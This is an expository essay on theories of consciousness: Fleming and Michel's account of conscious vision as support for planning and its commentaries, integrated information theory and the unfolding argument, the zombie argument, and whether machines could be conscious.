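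Even if awareness takes only 200 milliseconds to arise, it is too slow for the quickest reactions, since people can start to move their eyes towards a picture of an animal in less than 150. But it could guide many ordinary movements while they are under way. Planning would then be only one use of conscious vision, and its speed would tell us much less about why it evolved.

### What distance buys

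Suppose a predator approaches at 5 metres a second. An animal that first sees it 2 metres away has 0.4 seconds to escape, so it needs a reflex, while one that first sees it 200 metres away has 40 seconds, enough to compare several escape routes.

Water makes distant things hard to see because it absorbs and scatters light. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength over about 24 metres in clear ocean water and over 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water. In air, the same loss takes more than 25,000 metres. According to Fleming and Michel, a fish may not see a predator until the predator is one or two body lengths away. An animal that can see a hundred times as far can watch about a million times as much space (100³).

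Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested whether seeing further makes planning worthwhile. In their computer simulation, prey tried to reach safety while a predator chased them through terrain with varying numbers of obstacles. Some prey acted from habit and others planned. Planning improved survival most when the terrain was moderately cluttered, likely because prey there could see far enough to choose a route from one hiding place to the next. Open ground offers nowhere to hide, and dense cover hides the predator as well as the prey.

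The simulation is good evidence that planning helps animals that can see far and live among patchy cover. But the simulated prey planned without awareness, so the result isn't evidence that planning requires conscious vision.

Several commentaries argue that water limits animals less than the argument requires. In *Fish see further than you might think*, Allen argues that the things that matter to a fish are far enough away to leave it more time than the 450-millisecond delay. This can be true in clear water, where a fish that sees the same predator from 10 metres away has 2 seconds, enough time to become aware of it even on the slowest estimate.

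Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, accept that conscious vision is too slow for escaping an ambush, but point out that animals make many slower decisions, such as where to feed, where to shelter and how to deal with others of their species. Cleaner fish search other fish for parasites, and can recognise marks on their own bodies in a mirror. Slow vision could help with all of this from half a metre away, because the animal needs time, and seeing danger from afar is only one way to get it. This is the most damaging objection to the second step.

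Browning and Veit also note that fish can hear, feel vibrations in the water and sense chemicals, and that some species can sense electric fields. These senses reach further underwater than vision does. In another commentary, Tony Cheng and Philip Tseng add that fish combine their senses. Goldfish, for example, startle more strongly when a sight and a sound occur together.

Fleming and Michel had already allowed for exceptions. Dolphins and whales descend from land mammals and use long-range echolocation. Coral reefs are as cluttered as many places on land, and groupers there show moray eels where prey is hiding. In *Looking ahead*, their reply to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel discuss other senses and visually guided behaviour in aquatic animals, and maintain that sensory horizons (how far an animal can sense without moving) constrain theories of consciousness and lead to testable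 hypotheses. The exceptions make the account more plausible but also change it. If reefs can favour planning as dry land did, what matters is clutter and time to act, and the move to land was just one way for animals to get them.

### Telling the world from a simulation

Someone standing by a fence might imagine the neighbour's dog jumping over it and decide to move, but they shouldn't run from the imagined dog. An animal that uses its visual system both to see and to simulate needs a way to tell the two apart, which reality monitoring provides.

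Fleming and Michel describe a second difficulty, which they call Hamlet's problem in perception. An animal with time to spare can always look for longer, but it must eventually stop and act. They propose that one mechanism deals with both difficulties by estimating how reliable each perceptual signal is and accepting the reliable ones as showing the current state of the world. Once a signal is reliable enough, the mechanism stops gathering evidence, and planning can begin. According to the *perceptual reality monitoring* theory, which Hakwan Lau has developed, a signal becomes conscious when this mechanism accepts it.

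There is evidence for part of this. Nadine Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues found that when people look for a faint pattern, what they see and what they imagine add together, and the total determines whether they judge the pattern to be real. Suppose the brain treats any signal above 10 as real. A faint pattern with a strength of 6 would fall short, but if the person also imagines it with a strength of 5, they will judge it real. In another experiment, people used their confidence to decide whether to take a second look, even though their accuracy was held constant. Monkeys with blindsight moved their eyes straight to a hidden target in the blind field and then kept searching, perhaps because their brains didn't register that they had found it.

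The findings support a mechanism that evaluates perceptual signals. Imagination is a problem for the further claim that a signal becomes conscious when this mechanism classifies it as real, because people are conscious of a dog they imagine. Fleming and Michel answer that the mechanism does classify the image as real, but other information then overrides it. They note that people with unusually vivid imagery also seem more prone to hallucinations. But picturing a dog doesn't usually give people even a brief impression that one is there. A simpler possibility is that the mechanism sorts contents that are already conscious into real and imagined.

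In this account the simulations are mostly unconscious, and awareness supplies the stable scene on which they run. In recordings from rats, activity alternated between cells representing two possible paths through a maze, switching about eight times a second. Fleming and Michel think such rapid simulations are probably unconscious, since otherwise they would keep interfering with perception. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, doubt that unconscious planning exists. If it doesn't, the only planning perceptual consciousness could be for is conscious planning, and they argue that it is for something else. The rat recordings don't settle whether unconscious planning exists, because cells can represent two paths without comparing or choosing between them.

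### Value, alarms and learning

An animal that is thirsty, hungry and in danger has to decide what to do first. One proposal is that feelings put these needs on a common scale, so that the animal can deal with the most urgent one. Veit argues for an evaluation-first view of this kind, in which consciousness began as feeling in the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago and long before vertebrates lived on land. Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, replies that the brain can also compare needs through unconscious emotion and the reward-learning system, neither of which requires experience.

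Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposed a different link between consciousness and value, which *The value of consciousness* develops. On their view, experience has value in itself for the organism that has it, so the organism can act on its own preferences, sometimes even when this endangers its survival, as when a person climbs dangerous mountains for the view. This fits human behaviour, but it is less clear why natural selection would favour an ability to act against one's own survival, unless flexible preferences increase fitness on average.

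The ALARM theory gives consciousness several functions, and planning comes last. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, distinguish three phenomena:

| Phenomenon | What it does |
|---|---|
| Basic arousal, such as pain | Raises an alarm when the body is in danger |
| General alertness | Lets an animal focus on one signal among several, and so learn and decide more flexibly |
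| Reflexive self-consciousness | Supports long-term planning that takes account of one's own mind and other minds |

When someone touches a hot stove, their hand pulls back before they feel any pain, so the pain can't cause the movement. Newen and Montemayor think pain is useful afterwards because it keeps the person from touching the stove again, makes them rest the hand while it heals, and teaches them to avoid a new danger after a single encounter.

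They believe that basic arousal doesn't need the cerebral cortex. Children born without most of their cortex seem to feel comfort and distress. Electrically stimulating part of the thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques, which then reacted to pain and to things around them but couldn't do tasks that need focused attention. Both the children and the macaques showed purposeful or responsive behaviour without normal attention. Neither could say whether they felt anything, though, so the evidence for experience is indirect.

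The alarm theory and the planning theory could both be right about different senses. Animals might have felt pain for a hundred million years before their descendants had conscious vision, a possibility Fleming and Michel leave open. The theories conflict more clearly over vision. If vision became conscious because focused attention helps animals learn, a fish that can attend to one thing among several could have conscious vision even if it cannot see far.

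Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, instead looks for something only a conscious process could do, and suggests that it is controlling gaze. In Lacalli's model, small groups of neurons each produce one point of the visual scene, and each group's location in the brain affects where its point appears. An animal could then learn to direct its gaze in a way that reflexes can't match. The theory is unusual and has little direct evidence, but it illustrates how a conscious picture could be useful without being a plan or a summary.

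### A trait that selection never favoured

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that being conscious of one's own mental states adds little to what those states already do, and that it probably arose as a by-product of other psychological processes. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) describes the related views of *conscious inessentialism*, which holds that most behaviour doesn't need consciousness, and *epiphenomenalism*, which holds that consciousness has no effects. The biologist Daichi Suzuki also doubts that consciousness is an adaptation. Herzog and Doerig warn in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* that Fleming and Michel's account may leave consciousness with no role, since the functions it lists could run without consciousness.

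A by-product can still have effects. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, not because it makes blood red, but the colour makes a wound easy to notice. Consciousness could likewise be a by-product of the way complicated brains work, one that no animal needed at first but that now has effects.

Epiphenomenalism is harder to defend. Fitch and colleagues point out that natural selection can act only on things that affect behaviour. A feeling with no effects could still exist as a by-product of a useful brain process, but selection couldn't shape it. It would then be unclear why burns hurt and food tastes good, because an animal with these feelings swapped would behave the same way. If feelings affect behaviour, selection can explain why they match the body's needs so well.

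Different kinds of consciousness may also have different evolutionary histories. Fitch and colleagues describe Irina Mikhalevich's argument that either sensory or emotional consciousness could be an adaptation and the other its by-product. If pain came first and visual experience used the same mechanisms, conscious vision wouldn't need a separate evolutionary explanation.

### What other animals could settle

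Fleming and Michel predict that in species with short visual range, later events should change what an animal sees over a shorter period, and that reality monitoring should occur only in species that can sense far ahead and simulate. To test the first prediction, researchers would have to train a fish to indicate which way a line is shifted. This may be possible, since monkeys have learned to hold a button whenever they see a face, and when each eye gets a different picture, they press and release it as we would expect from people's reports.

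Mammals and birds both descend from the vertebrates that left the water, so they are not independent evidence for a link between land and planning. Better evidence would come from lineages that gained or lost long-range vision independently. Researchers could compare reef fish with close relatives in open water, or test archerfish, which live underwater but hunt insects above the surface. The link would have strong support if the period of integration grew with visual range in several unrelated lineages. If open-water fish also had a 400-millisecond window, that would be strong evidence against step two.

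Even a perfect match would leave open which animals have visual experience, because rival theories use different criteria for it. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg look for *unlimited associative learning*, an open-ended ability to learn that combines several senses, memory and a sense of what is good or bad. They find it in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Jablonka and Englander's commentary *Conscious vision in fish* accordingly argues that most fish probably have conscious vision, which evolved well before life on land. A fish that learns in this way but integrates what it sees over a short period would be conscious under Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory but visually unconscious under the planning theory, and more tests of its learning or timing wouldn't settle the disagreement.

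In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor worries that the field is vulnerable to wishful thinking, because comfortable theories will do better than they deserve when evidence can't decide between them. No evidence can prove that a fish does or doesn't have a point of view, and people who eat fish may welcome a theory on which it doesn't. In one study, people who expected to eat meat soon attributed less of a mind to cows and sheep than people who expected to eat fruit. Mazor doesn't say that Fleming and Michel's theory is false or that they reason this way on purpose. The worry applies equally to people who keep fish and would like them to be conscious.

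Fleming and Michel's theory makes predictions that researchers can test in people. The period of integration should lengthen when the evidence is less reliable, as in fog, and rapid simulations in the brain should begin only once a person is confident enough of what they see. de Weerd and Dung (2025) argue against using evolution as the main test of theories of consciousness, which seems right here. If planning in people turned out not to depend on awareness, a good match between planning and visual range in other animals would be evidence only about how planning evolved.

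### Would any of this make the summary lossy?

The moving lines do show a real loss of detail. A right shift followed by a left one, a left shift followed by a right one, and no shift at all can produce the same straight lines, so viewers can't recover the original from what they see. The brain loses this detail because it combines evidence over time, which Fleming and Michel's account requires because they think a planner has to work from a scene that stays still. Their account doesn't require the scene to be sparse. The mechanism could accept a richly detailed picture as real, and a separate step could leave out irrelevant obstacles, as in value-guided construal.

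Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues argue that planning needs a settled scene, which is a separate reason for the loss of information. But a reality monitor doesn't have to settle on a single interpretation. As another of the 2026 commentaries points out, some mistakes do much more harm than others, so a brain might do better to keep two versions of the scene, or to switch between them, than to accept only the likelier one. For example, the hiker at the frozen pond would be safer doing either.

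A common scale for needs has to be lossy. If thirst and fear both score 7, an animal can't tell from the score whether to look for water or run. Yet thirst and fear feel different, so what we experience must contain more than the score. The ALARM theory comes closest to requiring compression. Newen and Montemayor, following Dehaene, say that general alertness lets an animal hold on to a sensory signal, compress it and store what matters. On their account, the animal compresses what it is already conscious of, so compression isn't what makes the experience conscious. If consciousness is a by-product, it will be as lossy or as detailed as whatever process produced it.

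## Would a complete functional account explain experience itself?

A 12-megapixel photograph contains about 36 megabytes of raw colour data, which a phone typically saves as a file of three or four megabytes. The file is a lossy summary, and nobody thinks it is conscious. The retina also discards detail. In its outer parts, each output cell pools signals from many light receptors, and people aren't aware of the pooling.

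The brain also seems to make more sophisticated summaries without awareness. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) describes an experiment in which a face flashed for 50 milliseconds between masks, followed by a clearly visible one. People recognised the second face faster when both showed the same person, even from completely different angles. Their brains had apparently reduced many possible images to one identity. Some people may have glimpsed the hidden face, as in other masking experiments, but that doubt doesn't apply to the retina, which also summarises without awareness.

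The claim that consciousness is identical to a summary of unconscious processing requires the summary to have the right functional role, which could be self-monitoring, use in planning or broadcast across the brain. Self-monitoring alone doesn't seem to be enough, because typists slow down after a mistake even when they haven't consciously noticed it. Use in planning doesn't seem to be enough either, because a satellite navigation system plans routes over a simplified map and presumably isn't conscious. Broadcast is more promising, because it makes information available to the systems for speech, memory and decision, which is roughly what conscious access requires.

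But once we add broadcast, the summary does little to explain why anything is conscious. The global workspace theory gives these verdicts:

| Case | Loses detail? | Broadcasts the result? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retina | Yes | No | No |
| A driver who notices the low-fuel light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An imaginary workspace that holds a whole scene in full detail | No | Yes | Yes |

The verdict changes with broadcast and stays the same whether or not detail is lost.

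The best argument for making loss part of the identity comes from ambiguous pictures. A person sees the Necker cube in one orientation at a time, and perhaps nothing could look like a spread of probabilities over both. Dehaene and colleagues quote the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who called consciousness "a very imperfect summary" of what the rest of the brain is doing. They attribute part of the imperfection to the workspace, which reduces many streams of probabilities to a single sample. If experience has to be definite, some loss is unavoidable, but perhaps only the probabilities have to be lost.

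The psychologist Max Velmans asks why any such function would suddenly switch consciousness on. He thinks many theories confuse what consciousness needs to exist with what gives it a particular form. Verbal thoughts need language, for example, but that doesn't explain why there is any experience for language to shape.

### The zombie argument

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how the brain tells stimuli apart, controls behaviour and produces reports. They may take centuries to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like. The hard problem is to explain why these processes come with experience.

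Chalmers's best-known argument that functions can't explain experience uses philosophical zombies:

1. We can coherently conceive of a creature that matches a person atom for atom but has no experience.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a creature, it is possible, at least in a world with different laws of nature.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts don't settle by themselves whether a creature has experience.
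4. So even a complete physical and functional account of the brain would leave experience unexplained.

A zombie that touched a hot stove would shout, pull its hand away and later complain about the pain. Its brain would make the same summaries as a person's and broadcast them to the same places. Chalmers doesn't believe zombies exist, but the argument requires only that they are possible in principle. It applies to every purely physical theory of consciousness.

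Dennett denied that zombies are possible. He argued that people who think they have imagined one haven't imagined everything it would have to do. Another way to resist the argument is to reject its second premise, that whatever is conceivable is possible. Someone in 1700 who didn't know what water was could have conceived of water that wasn't made of hydrogen and oxygen, but that didn't make it possible.

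Defenders of the argument answer that the person in 1700 was imagining some other liquid that looked like water. We can't be making the same mistake about pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, reply that this relies on an implausibly strong idea of self-knowledge. A person in pain knows how it feels, but it doesn't follow that the feeling reveals everything about what pain is. They point out that zombies and similar thought experiments ask us to imagine a completed science, which nobody can do, so our intuitions may reflect only our present ignorance. This seems a good reason not to treat the argument as proof that functional explanations must fail, but it doesn't show that they will succeed, because later discoveries might support Chalmers.

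### Why people say there is a problem

A zombie would also insist that it was conscious and that its consciousness was hard to explain. So it should be possible to explain why people say these things without adding experience to the physical processes. Chalmers calls finding this explanation the *meta-problem* of consciousness. Psychologists and neuroscientists can study it with their usual methods because it concerns what people say and believe.

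The loss of information could be more useful for explaining why a functional account seems to leave something out than for showing that experience is identical to a summary. Someone who sees a line at a precise angle but can describe it only as "leaning left" will correctly feel that the words leave something out. Graziano's attention schema theory applies the same idea to the brain's description of its own activity, though it doesn't fully explain why people think experience *can't* be physical.

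If scientists solved the meta-problem by explaining why people believe they are conscious, illusionists could argue that we no longer have a reason to believe that experience has any special qualities. Similarly, we discount someone's belief about which way is north once we learn that a magnet was next to their compass. But explaining a belief doesn't always undermine it. For example, people can believe it is raining because rain is falling on them. If experience consists in some of the brain processes that lead people to talk about it, a solution to the meta-problem would include experience under another name. An ordinary functionalist could therefore accept the same solution as an illusionist and still hold that experience is what it seems to be.

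### Will the gap close by itself?

Many scientists expect the hard problem to fade as they explain more of what the brain does. People once thought that life required a special force, until biologists explained growth, reproduction and metabolism without one. Dehaene and colleagues point out that people who lose broadcast and self-monitoring seem to lose experience too, as in blindsight.

Olivia Carter and six colleagues, including Block, Koch and Lamme, objected in a 2018 letter that neither capacity is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this objection assumes what Carter's group needs to show. The working hypothesis of Dehaene's group is that experience is nothing more than a combination of specific forms of processing.

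The evidence from blindsight is compatible with both views. Experience and the processing should disappear together if they are the same thing, but also if the processing causes experience or if both depend on the same brain tissue. The comparison with life doesn't settle the question either. People who believed in a vital force doubted that physical mechanisms could *do* what living things do, and biologists showed that they could. But the philosopher Joseph Levine argues that for any scientific explanation of consciousness, we could still ask why the process it describes is conscious. Nobody knows whether that question will still seem reasonable once we have such an explanation.

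Herzog and Doerig object to Fleming and Michel that the functions in the planning theory could run without consciousness. This objection threatens other functional accounts too. Herzog and Doerig think current theories in general try to explain too much with a few factors.

A functionalist can answer that if consciousness consists in these functions working together, no system could have them all and lack consciousness, and that claiming otherwise simply denies the theory. But each function seems easy to build. A chess program simulates outcomes, and a few lines of code could determine when to stop collecting evidence or label a signal as real or simulated. Someone who accepts the theory has to say either that a small robot with all these abilities would be conscious, which most theorists would find hard to believe, or that it would need something more, which leaves the theory incomplete.

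As Seth argues, consciousness may still play a role when humans do something that other systems could do without it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that consciousness is identical to these functions than against the claim that human brains use consciousness to perform them.

### Consciousness as causal structure

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with how the parts of a system affect one another, regardless of the system's role in planning or report. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it, and Koch later became one of its main supporters. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, argue that it is almost impossible to derive experience by starting with the brain. They propose starting with experience and asking what kind of physical system could have its properties.

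Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five properties that they think every experience must have: it exists for the person who has it, it is specific, it is unified, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. Unity means, for example, that someone who wakes up in a white room sees the wall, the bed and their own body in a single scene, and doesn't experience its left and right halves separately. The theory requires the physical basis of experience to have a corresponding version of each property, expressed in terms of cause and effect.

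Two simple pairs of units illustrate the unity requirement. If each unit copies the other's previous state, cutting the connections between them stops each from affecting what the other does next, so the pair had some causal power that its parts lack. If each unit copies only itself, there are no connections to cut, and the pair is two separate things. The measure φ ("phi") is the amount of causal power that a system loses when we divide it at its weakest point. It is above zero for the first pair and zero for the second. It is also zero for a *feedforward* system, in which signals travel in only one direction, so according to IIT such a system can't be conscious.

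This might explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute so little to consciousness, although it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Much of its processing is feedforward. People who lose most of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't complain that they are less conscious. Global workspace theory offers another explanation, that the cerebellum doesn't broadcast its results, so the example doesn't favour either theory.

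If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, experience isn't identical to the summary. A summary passed in one direction to a planner wouldn't be conscious, however useful it was, and a system could have rich experience without reporting or planning anything. The evidence for IIT is mixed, since the Cogitate experiment didn't find the sustained synchrony that the theory predicted at the back of the brain.

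IIT also faces the hard problem. Albantakis and colleagues propose that an experience *is* a certain structure of causes and effects, and defend this as the best explanation of features of experience such as why space feels extended. Levine can still ask why that structure should feel like anything, as he can about a global workspace. A zombie would have the same causal structure as the person it copies, so Chalmers's argument applies to IIT as much as to functionalism.

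### The unfolding argument

Suppose 100 neurons send signals to one another for ten steps. An engineer could build ten layers of 100 neurons, each doing what the original group did at one step and passing the result to the next. This *unfolded* network would have 1,000 neurons and no loops but give the same output for the same input. According to IIT, the original might be conscious, but the copy couldn't be.

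Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this to argue that IIT is either false or outside science. Their argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports.
2. For any system with loops, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it measures what happens inside them.
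4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because how the two are related is what they want to find out.

Supporters of IIT must either accept that the unfolded system could be conscious, which would make their theory false, or insist that it isn't, which no experiment could confirm. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person still says they can hear the rain. Doerig and colleagues also describe how to build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

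Supporters of IIT accept the second premise. The 2022 preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious system can perform any behaviour that a conscious one can. The unfolded copy in the example needs more parts than the original, but not every feedforward copy does. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) shows how to build feedforward copies with the same number of possible states as the originals.

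He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, made the argument exact with two tiny networks. One had four units connected in loops and a φ of 0.28 bits, and the other was a feedforward chain with a φ of zero. Their outputs were identical at the moment they responded, so no test of those outputs could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, however, would give odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Scientists can therefore measure causal structure, at least in small systems. It would be much harder in a brain. When one of the four units was left unrecorded, networks whose φ differed by as much as 1.13 bits could produce identical data. Even a perfect measurement would show only which network has loops, leaving open whether loops make a system conscious.

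Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) reply in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalist theories. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. If each of ten remarks could be any of 1,000 sentences, the table would need 10³⁰ entries. Nobody could build it, but the same is true of an unfolded human brain. A look-up table could give the same answers as a person with a global workspace. If identical behaviour makes it unscientific to say that loops matter to consciousness, the same should apply to a workspace.

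Doerig and colleagues argued that functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument because a feedforward network can also broadcast information. When critics raised the look-up table, defenders of the argument answered that if we define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. That seems wrong, because contents in a workspace compete and the winner becomes available to many processes, while the table has no competing contents and no processes that could use a winner. Saying that it has a workspace because it gives the right answers treats consciousness as a matter of outward behaviour alone, which most functionalists reject.

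The same problem arises for the identity claim, that consciousness consists in having a summary in the right functional role. A look-up table could answer every question about a street scene without summarising it, so anyone who accepts the claim must care about what happens between input and output, as supporters of IIT do. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a functionalism of this kind, in which unfolding a system preserves its behaviour but not the internal organisation that matters for consciousness.

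Usher and colleagues also reject the restriction on evidence. They suggest studying humans first, for example by disrupting the feedback loops in volunteers' brains and asking whether their experience changes. If it does, we would have some reason to doubt that a feedforward robot is conscious, because it would lack something that human consciousness seems to need. This is a sensible way to study people, but it can't easily separate structure from function, because a magnetic pulse that disrupts feedback also changes what the brain can do with the information. A functionalist would therefore expect experience to change too.

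The dispute became unusually bitter after more than 100 academics called IIT pseudoscience. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) defends the charge by arguing that nobody could test the theory's core claims, even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the real crisis is in the dominant view that consciousness is a kind of computation.

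In *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, Michel and Lau distinguish a strong version of IIT, on which integrated information constitutes experience, from a weak version, on which it is only a marker that tends to accompany experience. Tests on sleeping, waking and comatose people can support the weak version, and Doerig and colleagues accept that φ might be a good marker, since a brain limited by the size of the skull needs efficient loops. The same distinction applies to the lossy summary. Finding that people have short, widely available representations whenever they are conscious would support the summary as a marker, but not the claim that having one is all there is to experience.

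### Two conditions for consciousness

In their 2025 proposal, Mudrik and colleagues treat experience and access as two conditions for any conscious state, and they think theories like IIT and the global workspace each explain only one. They say the experience condition requires content in a form that *could* feel like something. IIT addresses this by describing how information must be organised, but it has no developed account of access. Global workspace theory has an account of access, but it doesn't specify which information could be experienced if the brain broadcast it.

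They compare this with the history of colour vision. One theory explained colour vision with three kinds of receptor and another with opposed pairs of colours, and scientists long treated them as rivals. Both turned out to be right, each about a different stage of the same process.

The proposal explains why being a summary isn't enough for consciousness. The retina's output fails the access condition, and a photograph file probably fails both conditions. The proposal also rules out experience overflowing access, though people might still experience more than they can report. But Mudrik and colleagues list the "right format" for experience as an open question. Until someone answers it, the first condition is close to requiring that conscious content be the kind of content that can be conscious. The comparison with colour vision is also optimistic, because scientists could trace the signal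 from receptors to opponent cells, but nobody can yet trace a step from organised, accessible information to a feeling.

The theories lead to different conclusions about machines. Dehaene and colleagues thought in 2017 that artificial neural networks mostly did what the human brain does unconsciously, but that a machine with both broadcast and self-monitoring would behave as though it were conscious. In their reply to Carter and colleagues, they added that it might have subjective experience. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing", even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a small example of a computer that simulates an integrated system but has a very different causal structure. Mudrik and colleagues allow that a machine could have access to information without experience,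 and leave open whether functionalism is true.
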